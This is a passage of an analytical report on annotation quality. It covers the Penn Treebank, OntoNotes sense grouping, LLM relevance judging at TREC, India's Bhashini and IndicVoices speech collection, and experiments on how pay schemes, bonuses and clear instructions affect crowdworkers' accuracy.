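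Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz tested tagging by hand against correcting a program's tags before adopting the second method. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand, then corrected the program's tags on four others. The researchers compared each annotator's tags with the other annotators' tags and with a carefully checked benchmark.

| Average result | Tagging by hand | Correcting the program |
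|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The large gain in speed is easy to believe, but the drop in disagreement is harder to interpret, because two people who overlook the same wrong tag will agree with each other. The benchmark helps because it could expose errors that both annotators missed. But everyone did the correcting second, after more practice, and their training had included 15 hours of correcting and only six of tagging. Marcus and colleagues also contradict themselves by giving the error rate of the corrected text as 5.4 percent in another sentence. If that were right, correcting would have saved time without improving accuracy.

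One text accounted for much of the disagreement in the correcting task. The guidelines didn't cover a symbol that the text used to stand for chemical and other formulas, so each annotator made up a rule. Without that text, disagreement fell to 3.5 percent.

The project dealt with doubt in two other sensible ways. Annotators could give a word two tags if they weren't sure or the sentence was ambiguous, so the finished corpus recorded some of the uncertainty. The researchers also cut the part-of-speech tags from the 87 in an older corpus to 36, mainly by removing distinctions that a user could recover from the word itself or the sentence structure. For example, the older corpus had separate tags for forms of "have", which anyone can identify by looking at the word.

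### The 90 percent rule

OntoNotes, a later corpus that DARPA also funded, included labels for word meanings. Dictionaries often split meanings so finely that annotators can't apply them consistently. In *OntoNotes*, Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) describe a procedure for dealing with this. A linguist sorts a word's dictionary senses into groups, and two annotators then label 50 sentences. If they agree on less than 90 percent, the linguist revises and clarifies the groups. Full annotation begins only after the word passes this test.

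WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, listed 22 senses of the verb "drive", which OntoNotes combines into groups. One group covers operating or travelling in a vehicle, so driving a truck and driving someone to school get the same label. Another covers forcing something into a position or state, and includes driving a nail, driving a herd and driving someone mad. A third includes hitting a golf ball.

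Merging some of these senses is clearly an improvement. WordNet separates driving a truck from driving a taxi, a distinction few people need. Merging driving a nail with driving a herd is more doubtful, because a German translator would use different verbs for them and OntoNotes was meant to cover several languages. Unlike the separate "have" tags that the Treebank dropped, this distinction can't be recovered from the word alone, so someone would have to relabel the sentences.

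It isn't clear from the 90 percent figure whether a revision clarified a category or just removed a difficult distinction. A project could find out by improving the definitions and retesting before it merges any senses. If agreement rises, the wording was at fault. If it rises only after a merger, the project has given up a distinction, and the people who will use the data should decide whether they can do without it. Brown, Rood and Palmer raise the possibility that annotators struggle because they see too many senses at once, in which case showing fewer at a time might help without any merging.

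Hovy and colleagues report that the groups made annotators at least three times as productive. They also cite a program that chose the right sense for 86.3 percent of verbs, about ten points higher than earlier results on the ungrouped senses. But choosing among four groups is easier than choosing among 22 senses, so the score could have risen even if the program was no better at telling meanings apart.

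The test is also rather weak. If annotators agree on 45 of 50 sentences, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent. A word with a true rate of 85 percent would pass about 22 percent of the time. Given three attempts on fresh sentences, it would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once, even if the revisions didn't improve agreement. Words with one dominant meaning pass more easily because the rule doesn't correct for chance agreement.

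Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in *OntoNotes*, used software that predicts word senses to flag cases where both annotators might have agreed on the wrong sense. They wrote that nobody had tried to find such errors automatically before.

A rule requiring 90 percent agreement would damage preference data more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two careful annotators agree 90 percent of the time only when the answers' scores differ by about 2.9 points. A contractor could meet the target by dropping every closer pair, but the reward model would then learn little about choosing between two decent answers. The contractor could also raise agreement by changing the question from "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer follows the format?"

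### Replacing the assessors with a model

Since 2024, researchers have argued over whether TREC needs human assessors at all. Microsoft had been using language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline measurements of Bing since late 2022. Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA, an open-source version of Microsoft's method, at TREC 2024. UMBRELA used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3, while NIST assessors judged 27 of the topics without the model's help.

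The researchers then used each set of grades to rank 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. Tau was 0.890 when they scored the top 20 results and 0.944 for the top 100. They conclude that the model's judgments can replace manual ones for comparing systems. The 0.890 is close to what Parry and colleagues got when they replaced one group of people with another, though on a different task. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second group of human assessors to compare with.

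However, a tau of 0.890 is compatible with serious mistakes about which systems are best, which is usually what researchers most want to know. The 77 sets of results form 2,926 pairs, and at that tau about 161 of them are in the opposite order. Completely reversing the top ten would change the order of only 45 pairs. Within single topics, the average tau was 0.553.

Soboroff, a NIST researcher who co-wrote that study, takes the opposite view in his own article. He argues that an evaluation can't give full credit to a system that is better than its answer key, because it counts the system as wrong when it finds a relevant passage that the key marks as irrelevant. He accepts that human judgments have the same limit, but the particular problem with using a model is that the search systems may be built on the same one.

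The model may wrongly judge passages relevant when they merely repeat the query's words, an error that Soboroff notes other researchers have seen. A search system using the same model may then rank those passages first and score well, while a better system loses points for leaving them out. Such shared errors don't average out as disagreements between assessors can. Soboroff presents an argument but no new experiment, and Upadhyay and colleagues don't report whether systems using GPT-4o did better under GPT-4o's grades. That comparison would do much to settle the question.

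The model was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave its top grade to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower, and to 263 that they also gave the top grade. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) also addresses this overrating. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well grade more strictly. But better grading wouldn't remove the circularity as long as developers use the same models in their search systems.

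Having people correct the model's grades is a natural compromise, and Upadhyay and colleagues tried two versions. In one, assessors saw only the passages the model hadn't rejected, without its grades. In the other, they also saw the grades. Within single topics, the average tau with the model was 0.616 without the grades and 0.718 with them. The two versions covered different topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that seeing the grades made people's judgments more like the model's. Neither version brought the system rankings noticeably closer to those from fully manual assessment.

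Showing annotators a model's choice would probably influence them more in preference comparisons, where there is often no clear error to catch. A public body that wants to know what people prefer should therefore collect at least some choices before annotators see a suggestion. This set needn't be huge, since the 27 fully manual topics at TREC 2024 needed about 9,000 judgments.

### Conditions in mass programmes

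The US projects were far smaller than the Korean and Chinese programmes. Voorhees's TREC-4 judgments came from 14 assessors, few enough for a manager to discuss every unclear case with the whole team. They could also be selective in hiring. The Treebank's linguists, for example, had studied the subject they were labelling, which China's safety standard doesn't require of annotators.

The users also differed. TREC's judgments go to research teams whose own systems are scored with them, and Soboroff says these teams enjoy finding the assessors' mistakes. By contrast, a start-up that downloads a free dataset from AI Hub may give up on it if the labels are bad.

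Publishing how often annotators agree is the easiest of these conditions for a ministry to copy. If a programme bought a million preference comparisons, having two more people independently judge 2,000 of them would add 0.4 percent to the labelling work and measure agreement to within about two percentage points. Finding thousands of annotators with the background of a retired intelligence analyst would be much harder.

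## India's public language-data programme

India's public data programme, Bhashini, also depends on finding people with a particular background, though often they only need to speak Bodo, Dogri or Santali. It belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and funds translation, speech recognition and similar tools in the 22 languages that the constitution recognises. According to PIB, the government's press office, these tools should also help people who struggle to read or type.

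Bhashini gets language data from people in two ways. Anyone can donate it through a website called Bhasha Daan ("language donation"), and research groups with government grants pay people to record, transcribe and translate. One of these groups is AI4Bharat, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. AI4Bharat's *Building an Open Data Infrastructure for Indian Languages* (2022) explains that the centre also serves as Bhashini's Data Management Unit, which creates open datasets in all 22 languages. The unit also writes the standards for data that other groups collect with Bhashini's money.

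### Donated sentences

On Bhasha Daan, volunteers read sentences aloud, type out recordings, translate, or copy text from pictures. They can also check other people's contributions, and they earn badges for taking part. Each task takes a few minutes, according to Apolitical's *India using AI to make government services available in 22 languages*.

Bhashini's official *Bhasha Daan* page lists fewer than 8,000 participants for any one kind of task. The business magazine Entrepreneur published an early count of how much volunteers had done. The speech category had 1,501 participants and 44 hours and 47 minutes of recordings in 12 languages, an average of less than two minutes per participant. Volunteers had verified about 55 percent of the recorded time. In the translation category, 572 participants had translated 3,096 sentences and validated 869.

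Entrepreneur reports translation progress as 3,965 sentences out of a target of 1.2 million. The first figure is the number of translations plus validations, so a sentence that one person translated and another checked counts twice. Counting checks gives volunteers credit for useful work, but it overstates the amount of data by 28 percent.

The Data Management Unit's standards appear in *Bhashini*, a page from the Linguistic Data Consortium for Indian Languages (LDC-IL). The unit gives "no assurance" that crowdsourced data, including Bhasha Daan's, follows its procedures or quality criteria, because the work is largely unsupervised. It still considers the data useful for training, but wants test sets produced by language experts who follow the guidelines strictly. The unit bases this judgement on how the work is supervised and gives no error rate for either kind of data.

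### How IndicVoices found its speakers

*IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented paid project, a speech collection. By the time of the paper, the project had collected 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts, covering all 22 languages, and transcribers had finished 1,639 of those hours. AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025) gives the goal as about 17,000 hours from more than 400 districts.

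Javed and colleagues required at least 15 percent of speakers to come from each of four age groups, and at least 15 percent from each of four levels of education, including no schooling. They also aimed for a balance of men and women and a mix of occupations. Commercial agencies could find suitable speakers for widely spoken languages such as Hindi and Tamil. For languages in remote areas, the project turned to universities, language foundations and people with field survey experience.

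In each district, one or two well-connected local people spread the word, and five to seven coordinators ran the sessions. Recruitment was still hard. In the first pilot, in Madurai, people hesitated to give personal details because they feared fraud. Too few people over 60 took part at first, so the team visited old-age homes and senior citizens' clubs.

Participants received half a day's local wage for a session of one to four hours, though the paper doesn't give the amount in rupees. Because the pay was fixed, they couldn't earn more by rushing through extra items, but those who finished sooner earned more per hour. Javed and colleagues would have liked four or five times as many speakers per district, each recording for a shorter time, but every additional speaker would still have cost half a day's wage. They therefore required at least 20 minutes from each speaker, and the average was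 about 27.

Participants used their own phones, so the recordings captured ordinary background noise and the sound quality of cheap microphones. They read sentences, gave voice commands, answered questions and acted out conversations. The team had to rewrite some prompts after trying them in villages. Many rural participants had never hailed a cab, for example, so the team asked them to arrange transport for cattle or grain instead. A contractor collecting chatbot prompts could easily make the same mistake by asking villagers to judge answers to questions that only city dwellers would ask.

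### What each check caught

The project added several of its checks only after finding that the earlier ones had failed.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator beside the speaker | Inaudible, irrelevant or padded answers; misread sentences | Noise that doesn't bother someone in the room; the coordinator's own interference |
| Video or live call to confirm identity | False age or gender; several people sharing an account; one person using several | Small errors in age; false details about education or work |
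| Central team listening to every recording | 23 types of fault, including echo, the wrong language and scripted answers | A rehearsed answer that sounds natural |
| Quota check in each district | Missing groups and overused topics | False details that passed the identity check |
| Two reviews of each transcript | Misheard words and nonstandard spellings | Mistakes in the draft that both reviewers accept |

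Coordinators listened to each answer and asked participants to record poor ones again. They still let through recordings that were too quiet or noisy. The researchers suspect that coordinators could still follow the speech in these because they had just been part of the conversation. Some coordinators also wrote out whole answers for participants to read, which ruined recordings meant to capture spontaneous speech.

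The central team had three to five experts for each language, who rated each recording as excellent, acceptable or not acceptable and noted every fault in the last two groups. A recording was acceptable if it had faults but a person could still transcribe it. Javed and colleagues plot the rejected share for each language but don't give an overall rate. The highest shares were in languages where the project ran several pilots before finding the right local partners, so high rejection rates there may be due more to the partners than to the speakers.

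The team added the identity check after some people entered a false age or gender to meet the quotas and others posed as several participants. Quotas and a fee per person both give people a reason to cheat. The team rejected people because of their age only when they looked far too old or young in the video, so someone of 58 could still have passed as 60. It deleted the videos after checking them, which protected participants but would have made it harder to recognise someone who came back under another name.

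#### When two transcripts are right

Many Hindi speakers pronounce *mujhe* ("to me") as *muje*, so even a careful transcriber must choose between writing the word as spoken and using the standard spelling. The project kept both versions. Transcribers wrote down what they heard, a reviewer checked it, and a senior reviewer checked it again and produced a second version in standard spelling. Users can choose the version that suits their purpose.

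This was a good solution because it replaced a vague instruction with two clear ones. In another case, annotators couldn't agree on where to divide long recordings into "logical" segments, so the team had software cut them at pauses instead. The segments became more uniform, but the cuts weren't necessarily in better places.

The reviewers worked from an existing transcript, so they were not independent annotators. The paper gives no inter-annotator agreement for the transcripts.

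The researchers trained a speech recogniser on the data, and it made fewer errors than every other system they tested. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The rate was 15.0 percent for Hindi and 31.2 percent for Tamil, compared with 20.5 percent and 58.9 percent for Google's model.

These results are good evidence that the data is useful, but they probably overstate how useful. The test recordings came from the same project, so the recogniser had learned the project's spelling rules, unlike the systems it was compared with. A system that wrote *mujhe* where the reference had *muje* would be marked wrong for the whole word. The error rates are also a poor guide to which language has the best labels. Malayalam had an error rate of 40.5 percent with 60 hours of training data, while Gujarati had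 21.4 percent with 15 hours. Malayalam expresses more in each word, so words can be long, and a single wrong letter can make the whole word count as an error.

Another project later cleaned up the audio for speech synthesis. *IndicVoices-R* (2024) reports that the cleaned audio matched or exceeded the quality of several existing speech-synthesis datasets. This supports the choice to record ordinary people on ordinary phones, though it concerns the sound more than the transcripts.

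#### Who checks the checkers

AI4Bharat's own staff carried out the central checks on IndicVoices. For translation, the Data Management Unit recommended a stricter process in which an outside body would certify each batch of 10,000 sentences. Translators with at least 15 years' experience would inspect a random 10 percent of training data and all test data. If a batch failed, the group that submitted it would rework and resubmit it, and the certifiers would draw a new sample.

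The sample is large enough, but the pass rule is weak. Certifiers score each translation from 0 to 4, yet a batch passes if they edited less than 10 percent of its words. Suppose every translation in a batch of 15-word sentences omits the word "not". Adding it back would change only about 7 percent of the words, so the batch would pass even though every sentence meant the opposite of the original. A limit on the share of translations with low scores would catch this.

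Reformers were still calling for outside checks in 2026. That February, BMZ Digital, the German development ministry's digital programme, published two reports on Indian voice technology. *Indic Voice Technologies For An Inclusive Digital India* (2026), which has a foreword by Bhashini's chief executive, lists quality assurance among the persistent gaps. *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* (2026) recommends shared standards and independent quality assurance. Both reports cover the whole field, so they don't show that any particular Bhashini dataset is poor.

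### Volunteers and paid speakers compared

Paid collection clearly achieved better coverage. IndicVoices had about 160 times as much speech as Bhasha Daan's early count, and it reached people who would probably never have found a website asking for donations. Besides money, this took local recruiters, home visits and suitable prompts. Even so, the budget would force the team to skip about 40 percent of the districts for Hindi and Urdu. Bhasha Daan has had time to grow since that early count, and it was still running in 2026, according to Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors*.

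The difference in contributors' motivation is less clear. Bhasha Daan offers badges and a chance to help one's language, while IndicVoices paid a wage. But older people in Jammu were keen to record for IndicVoices partly because they wanted to preserve Dogri. Volunteers have less reason than paid contributors to invent extra identities, though badges could still encourage them to hurry.

The paid project verified its recordings much more thoroughly. Its experts listened to every one, whereas Bhasha Daan relied on other volunteers, who had verified just over half of the speech in the early count. But more checking doesn't prove that the accepted data was more accurate. Neither the unit's standards nor the IndicVoices paper compares the accuracy of volunteers and paid workers on the same items.

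### Karya's software and Karya's wages

IndicVoices collected most of its recordings with an adapted version of Karya, an open-source app from Microsoft that works without a constant internet connection. Javed and colleagues credit the platform to a 2019 paper by Manu Chopra and others on crowdsourced work in low-resource settings.

Karya is a platform that gives data work to rural Indians. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) calls it an ethical alternative because it promises fair wages, but doesn't give Karya's pay rates or measure the quality of its labels. Finding out whether better pay improves labels would take an experiment that varies the pay.

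IndicVoices used Karya's software but found speakers through its own partners and paid them the going local rate, so this use of public money did not test Karya's wages. The ministry's grant covered the translators, transcribers, reviewers and language experts. Two philanthropic funders, the EkStep Foundation and Nilekani Philanthropies, paid for project managers and other costs.

### Training centres for annotators

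The IndiaAI Mission, a newer programme launched in March 2024, funds training for people who could do this work. In July 2025, the government approved 27 data labs in smaller cities. Bose (2025) reports in *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities* that each lab can receive 6.9 million rupees (roughly 80,000 US dollars) over three years. The labs' courses include 120 hours on the fundamentals of data annotation, according to IndiaAI.

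The plans then grew quickly, and that September the IT minister announced more than 500 labs, according to IANS's *Govt to develop 500 data labs across nation under 'India AI Mission'*. By the end of 2025, 31 had opened, according to PIB. In 2026, Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reported that 543 labs had been approved for industrial training institutes and polytechnics, though approval means only that the government intends to set up a lab.

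A 120-hour course is far longer than the hour or two of training that critics complained about in South Korea, whose programme also aimed to create jobs. It could teach annotators to apply a specification carefully and use the software well, but not to judge expert answers.

Trained annotators also need employers who let them work carefully. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for the car industry. Companies commonly raised the daily target as soon as annotators could meet it, while still demanding high quality. These firms were private, but graduates of the new labs may well take similar jobs. The government could learn more by following a sample of graduates and testing them on gold items than by counting certificates.

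### From transcripts to preferences

Reviewers can check a disputed transcript against the recording, but preference comparisons have no such recording. If one transcriber hears *fifteen* and another hears *fifty*, a third can listen again. Even the dispute over *muje* disappears once the instructions specify which spelling to use.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives two correct explanations of how to claim a pension, one in formal Hindi and one in everyday Hindi mixed with English words. A retired teacher prefers the first and a shopkeeper prefers the second. A senior reviewer could check the facts about the pension, but if she overruled either preference, she would only be recording her own taste.

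Quotas would also work differently in preference data than in speech data. In a speech dataset, each recording from an older speaker has its own transcript, so a model can learn that person's accent alongside everyone else's. A single reward model has to give each answer one score. If people over 60 supply 15 percent of the comparisons and prefer a formal answer 80 percent of the time, while everyone else prefers an everyday one 70 percent of the time, the everyday answer wins 62.5 percent of all comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, including the older group reduces the everyday answer's lead in reward score from about 0.85 points to 0.51, but that answer still scores higher, even though most older people prefer the formal one.

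Much of the fieldwork would carry over to collecting preference data, including the local recruiters, the identity checks and the prompts rewritten for villages. The coordinators would pose a greater risk to preference data than to speech recordings. They read prompts aloud to people who couldn't read well, and for a preference comparison they would have to read out both answers and might read one with more enthusiasm. The central IndicVoices team could often hear when a speaker was reading an answer a coordinator had scripted, but it would not be able to tell from a recorded choice whether a coordinator had suggested it.

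## Experiments on pay, piece rates and instructions

Suppose a platform pays 100 won per accepted item, and a careful annotator needs 60 seconds for each. Careful work then earns 6,000 won an hour, less than South Korea's 2020 minimum wage. An annotator who spends only 20 seconds on each item finishes 180 an hour and earns 18,000 won if inspectors accept them all. Careful work pays better only if inspectors accept fewer than a third of the rushed items.

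Ordinary spot checks fall far short of that. If 40 percent of rushed items are wrong and inspectors check a random 10 percent of the work, they reject 4 percent of rushed items. Annotators are paid for the other 96 percent, so rushing earns 17,280 won an hour. Making them redo rejected items properly before they get paid, as CrowdWorks did, would only lower this to about 16,100 won.

Raising the piece rate doesn't help. If the rate is $w$ and inspectors accept a share $a$ of rushed items, care pays better when

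$$\frac{3600}{60}\,w > \frac{3600}{20}\,w\,a$$

The rate cancels out, leaving $a < 1/3$. At 200 won an item, a worker earns 12,000 won an hour by working carefully and 34,560 won by rushing.

This model assumes that careful work always passes, that inspectors catch every error in the items they check, and that annotators always have another item to label. It also assumes that annotators care only about hourly earnings, though many people dislike doing a job badly. It assumes that an annotator loses only the fee for a rejected item, though a contract can change this.

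For example, inspectors could check ten items from each batch of 100 and refuse to pay for the batch if they find three or more errors. An annotator who gets 40 percent of items wrong would have about 17 percent of batches accepted and earn about 3,000 won an hour. One who gets 5 percent wrong would have about 99 percent accepted and earn about 5,900 won. The more careful annotator now earns more, although inspectors still check only a tenth of the work. However, someone who honestly misreads an instruction could lose the pay for 100 minutes of careful work.

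The threat of losing future work can also give annotators a reason to be careful, and then the piece rate does matter. If an annotator could earn 5,000 won an hour elsewhere, a job that pays 6,000 won an hour for careful work is hardly worth protecting. At double the piece rate, the same job pays 12,000 won an hour, 7,000 more than the alternative. Researchers have tested a third option, a bonus for accuracy, more than the other two.

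### Paying by the item, the mark or the minute

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared three ways of paying people roughly the same hourly amount. Workers looked for small dips in a star's brightness, which can mean that a planet is passing in front of it. The researchers had added simulated dips, whose positions they knew, to some of the brightness graphs. They randomly assigned 356 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to one of the three schemes. None of the schemes tied pay to accuracy.

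| Pay | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid per graph, the ordinary piece rate, were the fastest and missed the most dips. Workers paid per mark drew about 40 percent more marks than those on a time wage, and more of their marks were wrong. They had much the same temptation as the annotators who had to find six labels in every Korean video clip.

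The time wage produced the best work, but it cost about 4.6 cents per graph, 40 percent more than the piece rate. A project with a fixed budget would have to decide whether gaining five points of precision and four of recall was worth labelling fewer graphs.

The piece-rate workers also rushed much less than the model predicts. The software let them move on after five seconds, yet they spent an average of 21 seconds on each graph. Many workers said they stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work, and some feared that the researchers would reject it. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection lowers a worker's approval rating and can shut them out of other jobs, so even workers on a plain piece rate risk losing future work. A public programme that hires people for one three-month project may not have this incentive to work carefully.

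There is less evidence on chatbot data. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed outside annotators paid per conversation and a smaller group of internal staff paid by the hour. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using documents it has looked up.) Internal staff did most of the reviewing. Of the outside conversations they rejected, 74 percent had at least one automated comment indicating that the annotator had not followed the instructions on complexity. This is consistent with piece rates encouraging haste, but the groups also differed in feedback and tasks, and the reviewers may have preferred their own team's work.

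*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator agreement, points out that a single piece rate is also a problem when items vary in difficulty. If one pair of chatbot answers takes 30 seconds to compare and another takes five minutes, the same fee pays a tenth as much per hour for the second pair. The review recommends setting fair hourly rates from observed completion times and paying more for complex items. A ministry could do this by timing a pilot before it fixes the price in a tender.

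### Higher pay and accuracy bonuses

Paying more per item, without tying the money to quality, can increase the amount of work people do without improving it. In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which people put images in order or found words in a jumble of letters. In one, raising the pay from 1 cent to as much as 10 cents led people to do more tasks, but their work was no more accurate. In the other, people did more when they were paid than when they weren't, but how much they were paid didn't affect the quantity or quality of their work. Mason and Watts suggested that better-paid workers also came to think their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them. They also found that paying only for a completed bundle of tasks got better work for less money than paying a piece rate.

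Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Some could earn another dollar if they found at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. Others got the extra dollar whatever they did, and a control group got no bonus. Under the usual conditions, with no promise that the work would be accepted, workers offered either bonus found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than the control group. Total pay averaged 97 cents a person with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

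To explain why the unconditional dollar worked, Ho and colleagues propose that workers always suspect that bad work will be rejected. In their model, a worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

$$U(q) = p\,P(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,P(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus, the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses, and $c(q)$ is the cost of effort. If workers believe that better work is more likely to be accepted, extra pay gives them more to lose if their work is rejected. The experiment supports this. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found even one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who weren't promised payment.

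This is compatible with the calculation in which the piece rate cancelled out. Ho and colleagues let each person do the task only once, so nobody could use the time saved by rushing to earn the fee again. Someone with a long queue of identical items can use that time to complete more of them, and a higher rate makes the saved time more valuable. Mason and Watts's workers could choose how many tasks to do, which may be why higher pay increased their output but not their accuracy. Annotators in large labelling programmes also have queues of tasks, so their position is similar to that of Mason and Watts's workers.

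#### When bonuses fail

Ho and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus and the target. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, but people found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. A 75 percent target helped and a 25 percent target probably did, but a 100 percent target had no clear effect, perhaps because some people gave up.

In another 2013 study, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of a bonus alone did not affect quality or effort. Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and that the study had no group without a bonus. Yin and colleagues also found that people worked better when the bonus rose from one task to a similar one, and worse when it fell. A contractor who cuts rates halfway through a project may therefore get worse labels than one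 who pays the lower rate from the start.

Bonuses don't improve accuracy on some tasks. When 220 people copied out handwritten text, the control group already got 95.2 percent of the words right, so there was little room to improve. Another 400 people transcribed speech with heavy accents. The control group got only 75.4 percent of the words right, but none of the bonuses for reaching 80, 85 or 90 percent raised accuracy. These annotators probably wrote down what they heard, and trying harder couldn't help them understand the accent.

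Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort produces better work. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, but time and accuracy were unrelated in both transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues suggest testing a task by running a small pilot at fixed pay and checking whether people who take longer do better. The test is cheap but imperfect, since people may take longer because they are careful or because they are struggling.

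Preference comparisons probably involve both kinds of work. An annotator with access to a medical reference could catch the dangerous advice in the ibuprofen example by spending a few more minutes, so a bonus might help. But more time won't necessarily help anyone decide which of two correct answers has the nicer tone.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also found that a bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Everyone got £1.95 for checking ten tables, and half were told that the most accurate 10 percent would receive another 75 pence. The bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per eligible person, or about 4 percent of the base pay, and many people may have doubted that they could win it.

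Difficulty was probably a larger obstacle. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for what counted. Beck and colleagues also found that participants who had to type in the correct value rejected fewer of the AI's figures and let more errors through. This could be a bigger problem under piece rates, because typing each correction delays the next paid item.

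*Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* notes that the studies in which pay improved quality all used work that someone could check objectively. These studies are therefore much better evidence about programmes that buy transcripts or bounding boxes than about those that buy opinions.

### Clear rules compared with a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested instructions and a bonus in the same experiment. Each of 307 annotators received one of three sets of instructions and sorted 100 photographs of building entrances into those a wheelchair user could get through without help and those with a barrier.

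| Instructions | What annotators read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | Wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, though a small doorstep may be acceptable; ramps must be easy and safe | 76.8% |
| Full rules | No steps; a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable; ramps must be easy and safe and have a handrail | 85.6% |

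About half the annotators in each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. Accuracy averaged 80.1 percent with the bonus and 78.2 percent without it. In the regression table, which adjusts for age, education and experience, the effect of full rules is 0.13 and that of the bonus is 0.02, so the rules helped several times as much as the bonus. Laux and colleagues describe these effects as 13 and 2 percentage points. But the table's constant is 4.27, which suggests that they used the logarithm of accuracy, since $e^{4.27}$ is about 71.5. If so, the rules raised accuracy by about 14 percent and the bonus by about 2 percent, which fits the group averages.

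Full rules also slowed annotators less than the bonus did. They added 15 percent to the time per image compared with the vague standard, while the bonus added 27 percent. Writing the rules takes additional time, but it only has to be done once.

The bonus was large for about five minutes' work, so its size is unlikely to explain the weak effect. However, only ten answers counted towards it, so winning depended partly on luck. Someone who was right 75 percent of the time had a 53 percent chance of winning, and someone who was right 85 percent of the time had an 82 percent chance. Counting more answers would have rewarded accuracy more consistently.

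The comparison also favours the full rules because the researchers used them to decide which answers were correct. An annotator with the vague standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, but the researchers would mark that answer wrong. Part of the 10.7-point gap may therefore come from giving one group the marking criteria. Laux and colleagues reply that they based the rules on German building codes, and that differing personal interpretations are undesirable in this task.

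That defence is reasonable for accessibility, and a public buyer usually wants annotators to apply its specification. It is weaker for matters of taste. A developer could get annotators to agree more often about chatbot answers by telling them to prefer the shorter of two correct ones, but the labels would record the developer's taste in length.

### Paying annotators to skip

A piece rate gives annotators a reason to guess when they don't know the answer. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that rewards them for admitting it. The task includes $G$ gold items, which the annotator can't identify, and every item has an "I'm not sure" button. The manager chooses a threshold $T$, the confidence below which annotators should skip. The payment is

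$$\text{pay} = \mu_{\min} + (\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min})\,T^G \prod_{i=1}^{G} \alpha_i$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible payments. The factor $\alpha_i$ is $1/T$ if the annotator gets gold item $i$ right, 1 if they skip it and 0 if they get it wrong.

With three gold items, a threshold of one half and payments from 0 to 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct gold answer doubles it, and a single wrong one reduces it to zero.

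Answering a gold item multiplies the expected reward by $p/T$, where $p$ is the annotator's confidence and $T$ is the threshold, while skipping leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an annotator who is 70 percent sure should answer, because 0.7/0.5 is 1.4, and one who is 40 percent sure should skip, because 0.4/0.5 is 0.8. When there are only two options, confidence in the best guess is never below 0.5, so the threshold has to be higher. At 0.75, an annotator who was 60 percent sure would skip.

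Shah and Zhou proved that their rule, under which a worker loses everything for one mistake, is the only one that meets two conditions. Honest skipping must maximise expected pay, and anyone who gets every attempted gold item wrong must receive only the minimum. Random guessers also earn very little under this rule. On three two-option items with a maximum of 80 cents, someone who guesses every answer would average 10 cents, compared with 40 cents if each correct answer added a third of the maximum.

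Shah and Zhou tried the method on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, ranging from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 people worked under an ordinary fee per correct answer, 35 under the skipping rule and 35 under a version that also asked how sure they were, making 945 completed tasks in total. Under both new schemes, a much smaller share of attempted answers were wrong, and total spending was similar or lower.

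The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule, because the ordinary scheme had no skip button. Workers might also have skipped hard questions under a normal piece rate if they had been allowed to. Shah and Zhou doubted that workers fully understood the rule in such a short time, and expected that moderate changes in the amounts would not have altered the results much.

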